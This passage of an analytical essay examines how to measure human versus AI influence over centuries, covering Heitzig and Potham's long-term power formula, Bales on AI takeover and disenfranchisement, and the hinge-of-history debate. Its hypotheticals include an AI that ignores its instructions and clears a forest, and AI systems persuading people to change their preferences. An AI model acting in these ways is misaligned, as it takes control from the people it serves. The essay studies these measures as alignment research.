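The measured effect of an act can depend on how outcomes are partitioned. If each possible list of future people counts as a separate outcome, a trivial act can have a large effect, as flipping the useless switches does in the four-room example. An analyst might instead use three outcomes: humans have died out, humans survive and govern themselves, or humans survive under someone else's control. Most changes in who is born would then have no predictable effect on the outcome.

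Grouping outcomes by importance assumes that the analyst knows which differences will matter. People in 1700 would probably have chosen different ones from people today, and people in 2300 may find our choices strange. Grouping also treats all outcomes within a group as equally good, even if one self-governing society is cruel and another is kind.

The number of groups matters too. Suppose one generation can reliably create a world government but nothing else on the list, while another can choose between independent states and space colonies. The first has 0 bits of individual power and the second has 1 bit. If the analyst splits world government into eight possible constitutions, and the first generation can choose any of them, its score rises to 3 bits and it moves ahead. Heitzig and Potham warn that this distortion can occur when some goals come in many more variations than others.

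### Credit when people build the AI

Over centuries, whether the effects of AI systems count as human influence depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose a town builds an AI system to manage a forest for 200 years and tells it to preserve the trees. If the system is obedient, the trees survive with probability 0.9. If the town had told it to clear the forest, the trees would have survived with probability 0.1.

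If the people had never existed, the forest would have survived with probability 0.95. If they had managed it without AI, the probability would have been 0.6. With a rival company's obedient system, it would have been 0.85. The table shows the difference between the actual probability and each of these alternatives, first for the obedient system and then for one that ignores its instructions and always clears the forest.

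| Alternative | Obedient AI | AI that always clears the forest |
|---|---|---|
| People gave the opposite instruction | +0.80 | 0 |
| People were absent | −0.05 | −0.95 |
| This AI was absent and people did the work | +0.30 | −0.60 |
| This AI was absent and people used a rival's | +0.05 | −0.85 |

Measuring people's influence by comparing the outcome with a world without them gives almost the opposite of what someone worried about losing control would want. The people seem to have almost no influence when they decide what happens to the forest, and a great deal when the AI ignores them. Removing the people also removes everything they would have built, so humans get credit under this baseline for whatever AI systems do, however far in the future.

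Comparing the outcomes with and without the AI measures what it added, but the result depends on what would have replaced it. If another company would have sold the town a similar system, each system can have a small effect even though AI systems as a group have a large one.

The first row is the best test of whether people still have control, but it starts after the town has built the AI. Before then, the people could have chosen to manage the forest themselves, which would have raised its chance of survival from 0 to 0.6 in the second case. They had influence when they made that choice and lost it afterwards, so a score for human influence must specify the time it applies to.

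Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses another baseline. He says that an AI takeover would disenfranchise humanity if people lost "whatever influence we would otherwise have" over the decisions that shape civilisation. The baseline is therefore a future without a takeover, which may differ greatly from the present. If people would have lost most of their influence anyway, for example to large bureaucracies, they would lose less to the takeover.

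Bales also considers a plan that humans make and AI systems carry out after humans have gone extinct. He says that humanity would, in a sense, still be directing civilisation. Humans also count as having influence under the first baseline, since a different plan would have led to a different future. A high score for human influence over the year 3000 therefore doesn't imply that any humans will be alive then.

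### Agents who do not exist yet

"Humanity" could mean the people alive today or everyone who will ever live. If each generation can rewrite the constitution, today's generation has no influence over the constitution in 2300, and the generation alive then has 1 bit. If today's generation can make its choice permanent, these scores are reversed. Humanity as a whole has 1 bit either way, so a single score for all generations would not show that one generation had taken control from every later one.

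It is just as unclear which AI system is being measured. In the shareholder vote, A might be the particular system that votes today or whichever system runs the fund at the time. As with the Montgomery bus passengers, a score for the role describes the position rather than whoever holds it. If the company has the same rules in a century and the other shareholders still flip coins, whoever then holds A's position will have an average causal effect of 3/4 on the vote, while today's system may have almost none.

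Agents' capacities also change over time. A list of today's actions leaves out those that require technologies nobody has invented yet, while a list of everything that might become possible includes actions that today's agents could never take. Future generations may coordinate better or worse than people do now, which would change their joint score even if no individual's options changed.

Bales notes that AI systems might influence civilisation indirectly by shaping human beliefs and preferences. Suppose people could choose either of two futures, but AI systems had persuaded all of them to want the first. The people's empowerment and individual power would be the same as before, because neither measure depends on which goal they have. To detect the persuasion, an analyst would have to treat people's preferences as another outcome and measure the AI systems' influence over them.

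### Long-term power

Heitzig and Potham extend their measure of a population's power, P, to the whole future:

$$L(s_t)=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\right)^{\rho}\right].$$

The calculation works as follows:

1. For each moment u in a possible future, turn the population's power into a penalty, 2 to the power −ηP. If η is 1, losing one bit of power doubles the penalty.
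2. Multiply the penalty by the discount factor γ once for each step into the future.
3. Add up the discounted penalties and raise the total to the power ρ.
4. Average over all possible futures, take the logarithm and reverse its sign.

A higher η favours futures in which power stays steady over time, and a higher ρ favours less uncertain futures. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version used the expected discounted sum without the logarithm, which ranks futures the same way as the newer formula with ρ = 1.

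With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 a year, the weight on a single year is 0.37 after 100 years and 0.00004 after 1,000. The first century gets 63% of the total weight. The discount comes from an axiom that Heitzig and Potham call impatience, under which having more power earlier and less later must score higher than the reverse. This axiom is a value judgement about when power matters, not a prediction of how quickly the effects of today's actions will fade. An analyst who justifies the discount by the risk of extinction would count that risk twice if the model already included it.

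Suppose P would otherwise stay constant, but it drops permanently by 1 bit. With η and ρ both equal to 1, the effect on the long-term score depends on when the drop begins:

| Drop begins | Fall in L (bits) |
|---|---|
| Now | 1 |
| In 100 years | 0.45 |
| In 1,000 years | 0.00006 |

Heitzig and Potham say that delays don't change the differences between the scores of an AI system's options, so the system still has a reason to avoid disempowering people in the far future. They argue that the logarithm turns a shared discount into a shared subtraction. This holds for the discount alone, but the years before the drop also add penalties to the sum. As the table shows, a long enough wait can make the difference between the scores almost disappear.

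A severe loss can still outweigh the discount. Suppose that 1,000 years from now everyone's individual power falls from 30 bits to 0, and that ξ, the parameter for equality between people, is 1. With η = 1, the penalty for the first year after the fall is about a billion times this year's penalty before discounting, and about 46,000 times after. With η = 0.4, the discounted penalty is only 0.18 times this year's. Readers can therefore learn little from the discount rate about how much the far future matters unless the analyst also reports η.

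A more serious problem is that the long-term score can be higher if everyone dies than if they survive. A colony of 1,024 people with 15 bits each has P = 5 when ξ = 1. With γ = 0.99 and the other two parameters equal to 1, its long-term score is −1.64 if the colony lasts forever and 1.74 if everyone dies after ten years and the model ends there. Each year in which people have limited power adds a penalty, so a history that ends sooner has fewer penalties.

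The cause is another axiom, which requires the score to stay the same when a final moment is added in which everyone is all-powerful. The end of history therefore scores the same as unlimited power. An analyst can avoid this by continuing to count the dead colonists at 0 bits each, which lowers the score to −16.5. But this requires a fixed list of people, and over centuries someone must decide whether to include those not yet born. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that very large applications are likely to raise problems of population ethics and of who counts as human.

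The order of the calculation matters too. Because the formula combines people's power at each moment before adding up the moments, it can't distinguish a society where people take turns being powerless from one where the same people are powerless all their lives. Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that scores each person's lifetime first. They prefer the original order partly because it gives a score for each moment, which lets researchers study the balance of power between generations and between humanity and AI.

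They also suggest using the measure to limit what an AI system may do while helping someone. An action would be permissible only if expected long-term power were at least as high as if the present generation's level continued forever. This protects later generations from losing what people have now, but the standard would be very low if the present generation had already lost most of its power.

### Philosophers on degrees of long-run influence

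Bales treats humanity's influence as a matter of degree. People are disenfranchised "to the extent that" they lack influence over the shape of civilisation. In one of his examples, humans keep control of most of Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. He describes humanity as largely disenfranchised in this case, because it has no say in most of what happens.

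The measures could give different results for Bales's example. Each person's power would be unchanged if everyone on Earth had the same options as before, but humanity's share of the galaxy's resources would be tiny. Bales accepts that some people would deny that this is disempowerment, since humans could still build a flourishing society. He leaves the question partly open because he thinks it is hard to separate what "disempowerment" means from whether the situation would be bad.

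He is also cautious about adding power up. Claiming that one side's gains equal the other's losses, he says, would require quantifying both and showing that they reduce to a common measure. He instead asks only whether empowering one side disempowers the other. His account therefore allows for more and less influence but provides no unit for measuring it.

A separate debate compares the influence of different periods of history. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live during "the hinge of history", the most dangerous and decisive period humanity will face. The forum post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* proposes a precise definition of influence for such claims. Under this definition, one time is more influential than another if you would rather give an extra unit of resources to an altruist living at the first time than to one living at the second, assuming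 both care about the long-run future and must spend the resources on direct work instead of investing them.

This definition ranks times but doesn't measure the total influence of the people alive at each time. Suppose $1 million lowers the risk of extinction by two percentage points in one century and by one point in another. The first century is more influential by this definition. But if altruists have $1 million in the first century and $50 million in the second, and every million in the second lowers the risk by one point, they can lower the risk by two points in the first century and 50 in the second.

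*Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) examines Parfit's claim that we are, and the published version (MacAskill 2022) argues that the claim is false. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, one of MacAskill's arguments is based on the very large number of people who may live after us. Even if only 100 million people were still to come, raising the claim's probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 would take evidence about 3 million times as strong as a randomised trial with a p-value of 0.05. His other argument is that influence has been increasing through history, so we should expect later people to have more influence than we do.

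The second argument depends on how likely it is that something important will become permanent before later people can influence it, and a past trend towards greater influence doesn't show how likely that is. In the constitution example, if the country can always switch, someone who chooses its constitution 100 years from now will have about 7.5 times as much effect on the constitution in 300 years as someone who chooses today. But if there is a 1% chance each year that the constitution becomes permanent, today's chooser has an effect of 0.34 and the later one has only 0.12, because there is a 63% chance that the constitution will already be permanent.

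Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, criticises both of MacAskill's arguments and says that MacAskill's definition of an influential time contains important unresolved ambiguities. Their dispute does not require a number for humanity's total influence. A ranking of times by influence may be enough to decide whether to spend resources now or save them, but it would not show whether humans or AI systems have more influence at any of those times.

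### One score for each scenario

Nobody knows which model of the next few centuries is right. For the founders of the country with two constitutions, three simple models give very different effects after 300 years:

| Scenario | Average causal effect |
|---|---|
| The country can always switch | 0.002 |
| There is a 1% chance each year of permanence | 0.34 |
| The first choice is permanent | 1 |

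An analyst could assign probabilities to the scenarios and report the average. With probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, the average is 0.016, and almost two-thirds of it comes from the last scenario. If the probability of that scenario rises to 5% and that of the first falls to 94%, the average rises to 0.056. The average mostly reflects a guess about permanence, and readers can't see that guess unless the analyst reports the scenarios separately.

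Averaging can also remove influence that exists in every scenario, as it did for the holder of the unlabelled remote control. If people think an AI system is equally likely to follow their instruction or do the opposite, they have 1 bit of empowerment in each scenario but 0 bits in a model that combines the two.

The scores by scenario measure how much the outcome depends on people's choices, and the combined score measures how much they can influence it with their present knowledge. A large gap between the two suggests that learning how the system works would give people more control.

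Long-term power handles uncertainty differently, by giving extra weight to bad futures. With ρ = 1, η = 1 and only one moment, an even chance of 10 bits or 0 bits gives a score of 1.0, far below the average of 5. This weighting may be sensible for an AI system that should avoid disasters, but the score alone doesn't distinguish this gamble from a guaranteed 1 bit.

Heitzig and Potham also propose adding the possibility of failure to the model, for example by assuming a small chance at each step that the AI system stops working or becomes corrupted. People who rely on the system completely would then score lower than people who could manage without it. The difficulty is that the analyst has to choose the failure rate. A 0.1% chance of permanent failure each year, for instance, gives about a 10% chance that the system will have failed within a century.

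Some comparisons don't need these probabilities. If one party's choice raises the chance of an outcome by more than another's does in every listed scenario, it also does so on average, whatever weights the analyst gives the scenarios. But a scenario missing from the list could reverse the conclusion.

Historical records can help narrow the list. How often countries have replaced their constitutions is evidence about the chance of switching, at least under past conditions. Records from before advanced AI are much weaker evidence about whether AI systems could make an arrangement permanent, for example by enforcing it after everyone who chose it had died.
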